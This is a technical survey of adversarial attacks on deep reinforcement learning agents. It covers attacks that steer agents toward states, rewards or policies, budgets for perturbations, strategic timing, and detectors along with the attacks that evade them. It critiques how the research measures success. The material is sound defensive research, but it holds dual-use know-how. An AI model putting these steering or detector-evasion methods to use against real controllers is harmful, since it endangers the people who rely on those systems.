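The enchanting attack tries to bring the agent from its current state s_t to a target state s_g after H steps. Lin and colleagues first search for a sequence of actions that leads to s_g, as if the attacker could control the agent completely. They then perturb the observation so that the agent takes the planned action.

The search requires predicting the result of a sequence of actions. Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction network on recorded play. Given the current screen and H actions, it predicts the screen H steps later. They score a sequence by the L2 distance between the predicted and target screens, where smaller is better.

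With six available actions, there are about 10³¹ possible sequences of 40 steps, far too many to try. Lin and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which improves a set of random guesses in rounds:

1. Draw 2,000 action sequences at random, using a probability for each action at each step.
2. Rank them by the distance between the predicted final screen and the target.
3. Keep the best 400 and reset the probabilities to match them, so that actions common among the good sequences become more likely.
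4. Repeat for five rounds, then take the sequence that ends closest to the target.

The attacker uses only the first action of this plan. Carlini and Wagner's optimiser finds a perturbation that makes the agent choose that action. Once the agent has acted, the attacker searches for a new plan from the next screen.

Replanning matters because the attacker's perturbations don't always make the agent take the intended action. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, a fixed plan of 40 actions will run without a failure only about 13% of the time, and after one wrong move the remaining actions no longer fit the agent's situation. With replanning, the attacker can make a new plan from wherever the agent ends up. Replanning also limits the harm from bad predictions, because the real screen replaces the predicted one at every step.

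Replanning can't repair every failure. The planner treats every action as one the attacker can induce, even after an attempt fails. If no permitted perturbation can make the agent turn left at a certain junction, the planner may keep proposing the left turn. Some failures, such as losing a life, are also irreversible.

The prediction network and the planner use no information about the agent, but finding the perturbation requires the agent's weights. The attack is also slow because it predicts 10,000 futures, in five rounds of 2,000 sequences, for every step of the game. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists the attack's computation as two forward passes and one backward pass, which leaves out most of this work. The survey also describes the attack as leading the agent to the worst state, whereas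 Lin and colleagues let the attacker specify any state.

### What the 70% success rate measured

Lin and colleagues tested the enchanting attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. To avoid biasing the test by picking target states by hand, they let the agent play for a while, saved the game, played H random actions and used the resulting state as the target. Then they restored the saved game and ran the attack. They repeated this from ten points spread evenly over an episode, with values of H from 1 to 120. An attempt counted as a success if the distance between the final and target screens, divided by the image resolution, was at most 1.

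For horizons below 40 steps, the success rate was above 70% in three of the five games. It was lower in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the video network, whose predictions were less accurate in those two games. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by planning with the real game instead of the network.

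Their abstract reports a success rate of more than 70% but omits that the horizon was limited, that the attack did worse in two games, and that the targets were chosen at random. The figure also rests on few starting points. Anyone who quotes it should include these conditions. Behzadan and Munir included the first two in their 2018 summary.

Every pair of screens would meet the success criterion if pixel values lay between 0 and 1, the scale on which the agents received their images. A screen of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values, so two screens could be at most √7,056 = 84 apart. Dividing that distance by 7,056 gives at most 0.012, and dividing it by the side length of 84 gives at most 1. Since some attempts failed, Lin and colleagues probably measured the distance on another scale or on other images, but they don't say which.

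If the pixel values ran from 0 to 255, how strict the test is depends on what "image resolution" means. Dividing by 7,056 would let almost 11% of the pixels flip from black to white, while dividing by 84 would not let even one pixel flip.

Neither version shows whether the agent reached a harmful state. Two Pong screens could differ only in the position of the ball, which covers four pixels. On one screen the ball is just in front of the agent's paddle, and on the other it has just gone past. Eight pixels differ, so the distance is at most √8 × 255, or about 721, which becomes 0.10 after division by 7,056. The looser test would treat the two screens as the same state, although the agent has lost the point in one of them. With the stricter test, a different digit in the score display could turn a success into a failure. A single screen also doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

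The random targets also weaken the evidence. Lin and colleagues chose none of them for being harmful, and a short burst of random actions usually leaves a game close to where it was. At a horizon of one step, an agent left alone would often land near the target. They report no success rate for such agents, so it is unclear how much of the 70% was due to the attack. Their test does suggest that an attacker can predict and control an agent well enough to produce a screen resembling a given one. To show that the attack can cause harm, they would have needed to define the target by the game's variables, such as a ball behind the paddle, and compare how often the agent got there with and without the attack.

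### Giving the attacker its own reward

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018), the attacker's goal is a reward function it chooses, rather than a target state. The attacker perturbs a trained agent's observations so that the agent collects this reward instead of the one its designers trained it to collect. The paper's example is a vehicle that should carry goods from a seaport to a sorting centre but delivers them to the attacker's property.

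The attack places a second neural network, g, in front of the victim, a trained DQN. The network g takes the stacked screens x and outputs a perturbation g(x). One layer shrinks the perturbation if its L2 norm exceeds a limit, and another keeps the pixel values of the perturbed input between 0 and 1. The victim then receives x + g(x).

Together, the two networks take in screens and put out one number per action, just as a DQN does. Tretschk and colleagues therefore train the pair as if it were a single DQN, with the attacker's reward r^A in the usual rule. Training moves

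Q(x + g(x), a) towards r^A + γ · maxₐ′ Q(x′ + g′(x′), a′)

where x′ is the next observation and g′ is an older copy of g. The victim's weights stay frozen, so only g changes. The gradient still has to pass back through the victim to reach g, which means that the attacker needs the victim's weights during training. Afterwards, each attack takes one pass through g, with no planning and no gradients.

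Tretschk and colleagues tested this in Pong. The attacker's reward was 1 each time the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line, wherever the opponent's paddle was, and 0 otherwise. All eight victims had learned to win. Three were ready-made agents from OpenAI's Baselines code library, trained on 200 million frames, and Tretschk and colleagues trained the other five on 80 million frames each. They trained a separate g for every victim and, for comparison, five agents from scratch on the centre reward. Each agent then played 40,000 frames from each of five random seeds.

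Without an attack, the victims earned around 100 centre points because they sometimes hit the centre while trying to win. Under attack, they earned far more, matching the agents trained from scratch.

This is better evidence of steering than the enchanting attack's test, because the score measures exactly what the attacker wanted, and the unattacked victims and specially trained agents provide low and high scores for comparison. But the experiment covers only one game and one substitute reward, and that reward suited the victims because aiming for the centre requires returning the ball, which they already did very well. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could draw out a skill the victim never learned.

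A larger budget also didn't always help. The centre reward rose as the budget increased from zero, but above the value used in the main experiment, results varied widely between victims. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that training became unstable, since a perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger budget because it could leave the extra unused.

### Why copying actions can fail

In the comparison attack in the same paper, one of the five agents trained from scratch on the centre reward picks an action, and FGSM then perturbs the screen to push the victim towards that action. Tretschk and colleagues adapted this attack from Behzadan and Munir's policy induction attack, which acts on agents that are still learning. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes the general pattern, in which the attacker trains a model on a reward the attacker chooses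 and then crafts inputs that make the victim act as the model would.

The attack's success depended on the victim. On the five agents that Tretschk and colleagues had trained themselves, it induced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the victims earned about as much centre reward as they did under g. On the three ready-made agents, it induced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of the time and the centre reward was much lower, although g still worked on them. Tretschk and colleagues suggest that longer training and a different schedule of random exploration made the ready-made agents more resistant to FGSM.

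They also suggest that g did better because it trained together with the victim. Suppose, for example, that an attacker wants a delivery robot to reach a certain door. The short route needs a left turn at a junction where no permitted perturbation makes the robot turn left, but a longer route uses only turns that the attacker can induce. An attacker who copies a policy trained without the victim sends the robot to the junction and fails there. If the attacker instead trains with the victim, it repeatedly gets no reward at that junction and learns to take the longer route.

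### A whole policy as the target

The attacker in *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) tries to make the victim follow a complete target policy, which can be a set of hand-written rules or another trained network.

Hussenot and colleagues' attack prepares one perturbation, or mask, for each action in the game. They record 10,000 observations of the victim playing and optimise each mask so that adding it to any of these screens makes the victim likely to take the corresponding action. During the game, the policy the attacker wants the victim to follow picks an action and the attacker adds the matching mask, which takes almost no computation. The mask alters only the newest of the four stacked screens. They argue that the older three are already in the agent's memory and that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker can rewrite them.

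They warn that inducing the chosen action at most steps doesn't prove that the victim's overall behaviour has changed. To test whether it has, they attack DQN agents in games where Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, scores clearly higher, and they use a Rainbow agent as the target policy. If the attacked DQN agent earns as much as the Rainbow agent, it has very likely adopted the Rainbow agent's way of playing, because it couldn't earn that much on its own. Different ways of playing can earn the same total reward, but a coincidence is unlikely in this setup.

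A successful attack in this experiment raises the agent's return. A tester who looks only for lost reward would conclude that the agent had withstood the attack, even though the attacker was choosing the agent's moves.

### Comparing the four kinds of target

The attacker can specify an action, a state, a reward or a policy.

| Target | What it can express | What the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
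| Action | One decision at one step | Knowledge of which action serves the attacker at that moment |
| State | A place to end up, by any route | The target state, a measure of closeness to it and a way to foresee where actions lead |
| Reward | Anything a score can capture, including repeated behaviour and trade-offs | A reward function and many episodes of training with the victim |
| Policy | A complete way of behaving, including the route | A working policy or recordings of the behaviour |

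Tretschk and colleagues argue that a target reward is more flexible than a target state and can encode it. The attacker can receive a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the state and 0 otherwise. No single state, however, can express a goal such as "slow down at every crossing". A reward given only on arrival leaves the attacker with nothing to learn from until the agent first reaches the state by chance. Schott and colleagues describe a method, Env-Search, that instead rewards the attacker with one divided by the distance to the target state, although it changes the environment and not the observations. This reward can guide the attacker before the agent arrives, but it makes the attack depend on a distance again, with the same risk that the agent gets close to the target state without producing the intended outcome.

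Hussenot and colleagues make a similar argument for policies, which they consider more general than a target action or a target state. In principle, rewards and policies can express much the same goals. Every reward function in a Markov decision process has an optimal policy, and the attacker can turn a deterministic policy into a reward function by giving a reward of 1 whenever the victim takes the action that the policy would take. In practice, an attacker with a target policy must first obtain that policy, often by training it on a reward, but can then reuse it against several victims. With a target reward, the attacker must train against each victim separately, as Tretschk and colleagues did eight times.

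The choice also determines what the attacker does when it can't make the victim behave exactly as intended. A reward lets the attacker compare imperfect outcomes, such as a late delivery and no delivery. A target policy gives no way to compare them unless the attacker adds a measure of how far the victim's behaviour is from that policy.

An attacker with a target reward doesn't always need the victim's weights. The learned attacker of 2021 works without them, and Schott and colleagues note that it could be rewarded for a goal other than lowering the agent's return. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, from 2020, takes a similar approach to agents that navigate to a goal, but its attacker alters their actions instead of their observations. Its attackers did significantly better when they observed only the agent's actions than when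 they also had other information. Extra information can't hurt an ideal attacker, so at least the better-informed attackers must have been far from optimal.

### Steering from demonstrations, and defending against it

Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to define, which can make it difficult to write a reward function or find a ready-made policy for them. *RAT* (2024) trains an "intention policy" from people's preferences about behaviour, and the attacker uses this policy as its target.

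Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024; latest version 2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, object that preference-based attacks still need the victim's weights and several compute-heavy optimisations. In their attack, the attacker only has to perform the desired behaviour several times and record it. Their examples include making a car slow down at a particular crossing to cause a traffic jam, and making a shopping site recommend the attacker's products.

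The attack uses the state-adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues, except that the attacker's rule ν may choose the false observation ŝ at random. The victim's behaviour under attack is then

(π∘ν)(a | s) = Σ_ŝ ν(ŝ | s) · π(a | ŝ)

The attacker wants the attacked victim's behaviour to be as close as possible to the target policy. Ordinary imitation learning would adjust the acting policy directly, but that policy belongs to the victim, and the attacker can change only ν. Yamabe and colleagues prove that finding the best ν is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the same set-up as for the learned attacker of 2021 but a different reward. Another network, the discriminator, provides this reward. It learns to distinguish the attacked victim's behaviour from the recordings, and the attacker's reward increases as the two become harder to tell apart.

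In the black-box version, the attacker sees the victim's inputs and actions. In the "no-box" version, the attacker doesn't see the actions, and the discriminator compares successive states. Yamabe and colleagues report that even the no-box attack performed about as well as earlier attacks that used the victim's weights. The attacker still needs to feed the victim false observations over many training episodes, which may be hard to do outside a simulator.

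Defences against reward-lowering attacks don't carry over easily here. Training an agent against an attacker helps less when the defender can't know which behaviour the real attacker will want, and guaranteeing a minimum return does little against an attacker whose goal isn't to lower it. Yamabe and colleagues derive an upper bound on the attacker's success for any target policy. The bound depends on how strongly the victim's action probabilities react to small changes in its observations, especially early in the episode, when a changed action alters every state that follows.

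Their defence penalises this sensitivity during training, with a weight that shrinks over the episode. In simulated robot tasks and grid worlds, it performed 28.2% better on the original task than a penalty of constant weight, with comparable robustness. They describe it as the first defence specifically for attacks that impose a chosen behaviour.

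## Limits on the attack, per observation and per episode

An attacker who could replace the agent's whole screen at every step wouldn't need adversarial examples, because footage from a different game would ruin its play just as well. Every attack test therefore limits how much the attacker may change in one observation and how often the attacker may act, and results mean little without these limits. Researchers write both limits in several ways that look alike, so the same ε can allow far more change in one paper than in another.

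### The budget for one observation

The Atari agents in the founding papers receive 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 values between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues used a single ε to set limits in three norms. The max norm limit lets each value change by up to ε. Changing every value by exactly ε gives an L2 norm of ε√28,224 = 168ε and an L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) of 28,224ε. They used these as the L2 and L1 limits, so this perturbation is allowed under all three.

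The norms differ in how much the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values. With ε = 0.001, no value can change by more than 0.001 under the max norm. The L2 limit is 0.168, and an attacker could apply all of it to one value, shifting it by 43 of the 255 grey levels. The L1 limit is 28 units, enough to add a fake ball in Pong.

In an 8-bit image, a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one grey level, so rounding removes it. A change must exceed about 0.002 to survive rounding, assuming the original value was a whole grey level. The value Goodfellow and colleagues used on photographs, 0.007, is about 1.8 grey levels and would round to 2. So an attack with ε = 0.001 under the max norm works only if the attacker can alter the network's input after any 8-bit storage. That requires deep access to the system, and it isn't obvious why an attacker with such access would limit the change to a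 quarter of a grey level.

In *The Faults in Our π\*s*, Behzadan and Munir describe an attacker that may modify at most B_p pixels at each step, with no stated limit on how much each one changes. This is an L0 budget. The 28 fully flipped values of the L1 attack would fit a budget of 28 pixels if they were all in one frame. If the attacker changed the same pixels in all four stacked frames, those values would cover only 7 screen positions, so the definition of a pixel budget should specify whether it counts positions or values.

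Observations that aren't images need other units. For the network-defence agent in the same paper, the limit is the number of false detections the attacker may plant at each step. For robots, ε usually applies to each sensor reading, and the readings have different scales. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* applies the limit to the raw readings, before the victim rescales them. If one reading normally varies by 0.05 and another by 2, a change of 0.1 is twice the normal variation of the first and a twentieth of the second. An ε for one robot therefore can't be compared with an ε for another, and the same ε allows a different change to the raw readings if the attacker adds the perturbation after the rescaling.

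### Two papers, one symbol

Tretschk and colleagues also limit the L2 length of the perturbation to a 28,224-value input, but they set the limit at 28,224ε, whereas Huang and colleagues set it at 168ε. The same ε therefore allows a perturbation 168 times as long under Tretschk and colleagues' limit. Their default ε of 0.0001 allows an L2 length of 2.82, which Huang and colleagues would write as ε = 0.0168. This is 16.8 times the length allowed by Huang and colleagues' ε of 0.001, even though the default ε is a tenth as large.

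| Limit as printed | What it allows in total | Grey levels per value if spread evenly | Values it can turn from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, max norm, ε = 0.001 | no value changes by more than 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues, L2, ε = 0.001 | L2 length 0.168 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues, L1, ε = 0.001 | changes add up to 28.2 | 0.26 | 28 |
| Max norm, ε = 0.007 | no value changes by more than 0.007 | 1.8 | 0 |
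| Tretschk and colleagues, L2, ε = 0.0001 | L2 length 2.82 | 4.3 | 7 |

Tretschk and colleagues say that perturbations of this size are visible but wouldn't hinder a human player. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, which people often associate with adversarial examples, and a reader who looked only at their ε would miss the difference.

Their FGSM comparison attack has a similar ambiguity. They searched for the ε that most often made the victim take the chosen action and settled on 0.00001, but they don't state how they scaled it. If it limits each value, as in the usual formula, the change is 0.0026 of a grey level. If it follows the scale of their main attack, the change is 0.43 of a grey level, which seems more plausible to me for a working attack.

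### The budget for a whole episode

Lin and colleagues wrote the limit over an episode into the attacker's problem. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ and a switch bₜ for each step, and solves

minimise R₁(s̄₁, …, s̄_L) subject to s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜ·δₜ, bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σ bₜ ≤ Γ

R₁ is the expected return from the first step. The agent sees the perturbed observation when bₜ is 1 and the true one when bₜ is 0. At most Γ steps can be attacked, where Γ is much smaller than L. The formula doesn't limit δₜ, so the size of each perturbation depends on the method that crafts it, here Carlini and Wagner's optimiser.

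Their attacker acts whenever the agent's preference for one action exceeds a threshold, instead of solving this problem or enforcing Γ directly. The number of attacked steps therefore depends on the threshold and can vary between episodes.

Behzadan and Munir limit the frequency instead, to at most one perturbed frame in every B_f. Over 1,000 steps, Γ = 250 and B_f = 4 both allow 250 attacks, but the frequency limit stops the attacker from concentrating them on the moments that matter. If the ball is near the agent's paddle for eight steps in a row, an attacker with Γ = 250 can perturb all eight, while one with B_f = 4 can perturb only two.

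*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* limits the attacker with a running allowance. At step t, the attacker may act only if it has made fewer than ξ·t attacks so far, where ξ is the permitted share of steps. With ξ = 0.25, an attacker can act only two or three times in the first ten steps, but one that waits until step 80 can perturb every step of an eight-step rally.

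An episode budget can also take the form of a penalty for each perturbed step. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), this penalty is 1, and the attacker tries to keep both the agent's return and the total penalty low. Combining these aims requires deciding how much of the agent's return one perturbed step is worth. If it is worth two points, the attacker should perturb only where doing so lowers the return by more than two points. The analysis also assumes that every targeted perturbation succeeds, so it does not consider perturbation size.

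### When the two budgets disagree

A uniform attack might use ε = 0.001 on all 1,000 steps of an episode, and a timed attack might use ε = 0.007 on 250 of them, both under the max norm.

| Measure | Uniform attack | Timed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Steps attacked | 1,000 | 250 |
| Largest change at any step | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| ε added up over the attacked steps | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Largest change after 8-bit rounding | none | 2 grey levels |

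The timed attack perturbs a quarter as many steps as the uniform attack, but its total perturbation is 75% larger and its largest perturbation at a single step is seven times as large. Its total would be smaller only if its ε were below 0.004. Lin and colleagues report that their timed attack reduced the reward as much as a uniform attack while perturbing a quarter as many steps. Its total perturbation is also a quarter as large only if both attacks use the same ε.

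The measure that matters depends on who or what might detect the attack. A person watching the screen would probably notice the worst frame. A detector that checks every frame separately has more chances to catch an attacker who alters more frames. If it catches each altered frame with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, an attack on 1,000 steps escapes detection about 0.004% of the time and an attack on 250 steps about 8% of the time. But if the attack on 250 steps uses larger perturbations, and the detector catches each of those with a probability of 4%, that attack also escapes only about 0.004% of the time and loses its advantage.

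### Frames the agent has already received

The stacked input creates a problem that neither budget covers. At step t, the agent's network receives frames t − 3 to t, the first three of which the agent has kept in memory from earlier steps. FGSM as Huang and colleagues apply it computes one perturbation for all 28,224 input values, so it alters the three old frames along with the new one. Each frame appears in four successive inputs, so under a uniform attack the network sees it altered differently each time.

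An attacker who tampers with a camera can't change frames already stored in the agent's memory. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) let the attacker read the agent's memory but not write to it. They argue that an attacker who could write to the memory could destroy the agent's performance directly and wouldn't need adversarial perturbations. Hussenot and colleagues had already limited their masks to the newest frame for a similar reason.

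An attacker restricted to the newest frame can change 7,056 values at each step instead of 28,224. In the linear approximation behind FGSM, the shift in the output grows with the number of values changed, so the attacker loses about three quarters of its immediate effect if the network weighs the four frames equally. But the altered frame stays in the stack for three more steps and keeps influencing the agent.

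When the network's input is a stack of four frames, an attack rate of 25% can describe two different attacks. An attacker who alters every fourth frame changes 25% of the frames, but every input contains one of them. Rewriting the whole stack at every fourth step changes 25% of the inputs, but alters every frame at some point in the episode.

The difference is larger for agents with longer memories. *WMAttack* (2026) targets a world-model agent, which learns to predict its environment and summarises all its past observations and actions in an internal state. One false image can influence that state long after the attack ends. The attacker may alter only the images entering the agent's encoder, not the environment's dynamics, the reward, or the agent's parameters and training data.

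### Computing the perturbation in time

A real attacker also has to compute each perturbation before the agent acts. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and agents commonly choose an action only every fourth frame, which leaves 67 milliseconds per decision. A researcher can pause a simulated game while an optimiser searches for a perturbation, but an attack on a moving car has to run in real time. The enchanting attack predicts 10,000 futures at every step, which would leave less than 7 microseconds for each one unless the attacker computed them in parallel.

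Tekgul and colleagues make this a condition of a realistic attack. Their attacker can't delay the task, reset the environment or return to an earlier state. They compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every observation, an approach known from image classifiers as a universal adversarial perturbation. The attacker:

1. Records the victim for one episode and copies its network.
2. Keeps only the recorded states in which the choice of action matters most.
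3. Goes through those states with a single mask. Where the mask doesn't change the agent's action, the attacker finds the smallest addition that does, adds it and cuts the result back to the limit ε.
4. Repeats this until the mask changes the action in a large enough share of the states.

Adding the mask during the game takes about 0.027 milliseconds, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. Both are well under the 16.7-millisecond deadline, so speed alone doesn't rule out every earlier method, though the slower ones do miss it. Tekgul and colleagues report in their slides that one attack, which computes its mask from the opening states of each episode, misses 102 states on average while it is computing. They list FGSM as fast enough but object that it has to rewrite the agent's memory.

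One version of their method, UAP-O, uses the same mask for all four stacked frames, so the attacker can add it to each frame on arrival and doesn't have to change the frame later. The other version, UAP-S, uses a different mask for each position in the stack. A frame's mask would then have to change as newer frames arrive, which seems to bring the memory problem back.

On Breakout, Freeway and Pong, the universal masks removed up to 100% of the agents' return with a max-norm limit of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. Schott and colleagues describe such masks as needing little computation but being less effective than perturbations made for each observation. Tekgul and colleagues found them about as effective as earlier attacks. Both statements may be right, because two attacks that remove all of the return look equally effective even if one is stronger.

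### Whether a small budget avoids detection

Most researchers justify their limits by the attacker's need to go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be detected. Tekgul and colleagues exclude swapped frames and random noise because they would be easy to detect. If the budget stands for the risk of detection, researchers can test how well it predicts that risk.

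In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (October 2017), Lin, Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. They then ran the agent's policy on both the predicted frame and the frame it had received. Without an attack, the two sets of action probabilities should be similar. If the L1 distance between them exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the agent acts on the predicted frame.

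They tested this on DQN agents in Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, and trained the predictor on a million frames of play per game. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version of it and Carlini and Wagner's method, each with a max-norm limit of 0.003, or about three quarters of a grey level. In the detection test, the attacker attacked at each step with probability 0.5, and they ran each game five times. Their detector did better than three detectors designed for single images. It also detected attacks that lasted 200 frames in a row, and agents that switched to the predicted frames kept much of their reward even when a large share of the steps were attacked.

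These results are curves rather than a single detection rate, and they count only the attacks that changed the agent's action. They still show that a program can detect a change too small for a person to see. The detector relies on the perturbation's effect on the agent's choices, so a smaller perturbation helps the attacker only if it also changes those choices less.

The test assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest that an informed attacker might start several steps early to corrupt the frames the predictor relies on. The attacker would then have to perturb more steps than the attack itself needs, which is one case where a limit on the number of steps has a clear meaning. Tekgul and colleagues later found that the visual foresight defence, which had restored performance under earlier attacks, failed to do so against universal masks, possibly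 because the mask is present in every earlier frame too.

Tekgul and colleagues built a detector that monitors the agent's actions rather than the pixels. It learns in a safe environment which actions tend to follow one another, and raises an alarm when the agent departs from that pattern. They say in their abstract that it detects all known adversarial perturbations against deep reinforcement learning agents, but the results in their slides are a better guide to what it can do. It worked against every attack in Pong, less well in Freeway, and did not work in Breakout, where it raised many false alarms for two of the agents.

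### Changes that a norm does not describe

An attacker can also avoid detection by making each false observation fit the ones before it. Xiaolin Sun and colleagues review two such approaches in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. One links the perturbations at consecutive steps but keeps the norm limit. The other, called illusory attacks, requires the whole sequence of false observations to be as likely as a normal one, which makes it hard to detect. Sun and colleagues say that illusory attacks don't scale to images.

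Their attack, SHIFT, has no norm limit. They argue that norm-bounded attacks can barely change the meaning of an image, even with a large ε, and that this is why defences have looked strong. In their driving example, a PGD attack with ε = 15/255 covers the camera image with visible noise but doesn't change where the pedestrians appear.

Pong illustrates why the choice of norm matters. The ball covers four pixels, so erasing it from one frame takes an L2 change of at most √4 = 2. Noise of 15/255 on all 7,056 pixels of that frame has an L2 length of 84 × 15/255, or about 4.9. The noise is the larger change in L2, even though it leaves the ball visible. The max-norm limit allows the noise but would forbid erasing a bright ball, because that means changing a few pixels by a lot.

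SHIFT produces its false frames with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The model learns from undisturbed play which frame is likely to come next. During the attack, a gradient steers it towards frames that make the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network, trained to reproduce normal frames, keeps the generated frames looking like normal ones.

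Xiaolin Sun and colleagues replace ε with four criteria that false observations should meet. A false observation is realistic if it lies close to some state that the game can produce. It changes the meaning if the nearest such state isn't the true one. It is aligned with history if that nearest state could have followed what the agent saw before. A sequence of observations is faithful to the trajectory if it stays close to the true states.

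They argue that existing attacks achieve at most two of three properties: changed meaning, alignment with history and faithfulness. Small norm-bounded perturbations are faithful and aligned with history but don't change the meaning. The SHIFT-O version removes a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate scene, and the sudden disappearance may not fit the earlier frames. The SHIFT-I version shows the driver a consistent but imaginary trip in which the car has already passed the crossing, though a single true image would expose the deception.

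These attacks were compared on Freeway against DP-DQN, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up the agent's observations. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 34.1 in this game. MinBest is an iterated version of the attack by Huang and colleagues.

| Attack | Agent's reward | Steps at which the agent's action changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
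| MinBest, 1/255 | 30.2 | 3.7% |
| MinBest, 15/255 | 29.4 | 7.3% |
| PA-AD, 1/255 | 30.8 | 6.5% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

The agent lost less than two points when ε was raised fifteenfold, under every norm-bounded attack used. The last two rows show that the defence had held only against a particular kind of change, though a tester who saw just the first six might conclude that it holds at any reasonable budget.

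This comparison covers one game and one defence, and it assumes a strong attacker who knows the victim's policy and defences and sees the true state at every step. Some of the claims go further than the results. SHIFT-O lowered the ordinary score by about 36% in the table above, although Xiaolin Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than 50%. PGD with ε = 1/255 did slightly better than either version of SHIFT on consistency between successive frames, although they describe both versions as stealthier than the earlier attacks on every measure. Those differences are within the spread between runs.

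SHIFT-I's limit on attacked steps doesn't limit how often the agent receives false observations. A step counts as attacked only if SHIFT-I also steers the agent towards a bad action, and at the other steps it keeps generating imaginary frames to keep the sequence consistent. A 25% limit for SHIFT-I therefore isn't comparable with the 25% of Lin and colleagues, whose agent sees the true frames at the other steps. Against an undefended DQN playing Freeway, SHIFT-I lowered the score more when it attacked a quarter of the steps (to 6.2) than when it attacked all of them (to 12.2). SHIFT-O lowered it to 19.6 with a quarter of the steps and to 1.2 with all of them.

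### Attackers who cannot alter observations

In many settings the attacker can't directly change the victim's observations. A driver can't edit the images from another car's camera but can swerve in front of that car. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trader, whose orders appear in everyone's market data but who can't change how other people's orders appear there.

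"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes attackers that share a simulated environment with a victim and influence it only by moving their own bodies. The attackers beat their victims reliably after training for less than 3% as many time steps as the victims. They won by falling to the ground in contorted positions, unlike normal opponents, and not by running, kicking or blocking better. Victims with humanoid bodies were much more vulnerable than victims with the simpler Ant body, and their networks' activity differed markedly from its usual pattern.

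No ε applies to this attack. Every observation the victim receives is true, so there is no perturbation to measure, and a defence that guarantees the same action within ε of the true observation gives no protection. A cap on attacked steps is also meaningless, because the opponent is present throughout the episode. The attack is easy to notice, since anyone watching would see an opponent lying on the floor.

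The environment sets the limits instead, since the attacker can do only what its body and the rules of the game permit. Attacks on the surroundings fall between this case and a tampered camera. In one that Behzadan and Munir describe, an attacker steers an autonomous vehicle by rearranging obstacles on the road. A sensible budget there would cover the number of obstacles and how far the attacker may move them. For adversarial policies, the remaining effort is in preparation, which the 3% figure partly measures. It counts the attacker's own training steps but not the work of getting a copy of the victim to practise against, which may be the harder part outside a simulator.

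## Choosing when to attack

An attacker who may alter 250 of an episode's 1,000 observations has to decide which 250. Lin and colleagues formulate a problem in which the attacker chooses the steps and the perturbations together to minimise the agent's expected return, using at most Γ attacks. This is a mixed integer program, which combines on/off choices with continuous quantities and is hard to solve in general. Trying every schedule is impractical even with the cap, because there are more than 10²⁴² ways to choose 250 steps from 1,000.

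For a small game with known rules, an attacker could still find the best schedule by extending the Bellman equation for the optimal adversary with a count of the attacks left. Let Vₙ(s) be the agent's expected return from state s when the attacker has n attacks left. Let Wₙ(s, ŝ) be its expected return when it is in s, observes ŝ at this step, and the attacker has n attacks left afterwards. Then

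Vₙ(s) = min( Wₙ(s, s), min over ŝ in B(s) of Wₙ₋₁(s, ŝ) )

Wₙ(s, s) is the return if the attacker waits, and the other term is the return if it attacks now. Attacking now is right only if saving the attack for later would do less damage. Suppose the attacker has one attack, and using it at step 10, 50 or 90 would reduce the agent's return by 3, 5 or 4 points. The attacker should wait for step 50, but a rule that considers only the current step can't determine this. An Atari game has too many states for this calculation, so practical methods replace it with something that takes less computation.

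### The gap between the best and worst action

Lin and colleagues attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. They reason that a well-trained agent has little preference when its choice makes no difference, as when the ball in Pong is far away, and a strong one when a wrong choice would cost it reward. For an A3C agent, they measure the preference as

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

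For a DQN agent, they apply the same measure to the softmax of its Q-values:

c(s) = maxₐ p(a | s) − minₐ p(a | s), where p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T)

The constant T, called the temperature, controls how heavily the softmax weights the highest value. Lin and colleagues set it to 1. Their strategically-timed attack perturbs the observation whenever c(sₜ) ≥ β, where β is a threshold the attacker chooses. The perturbation is meant to make the agent take its least-preferred action.

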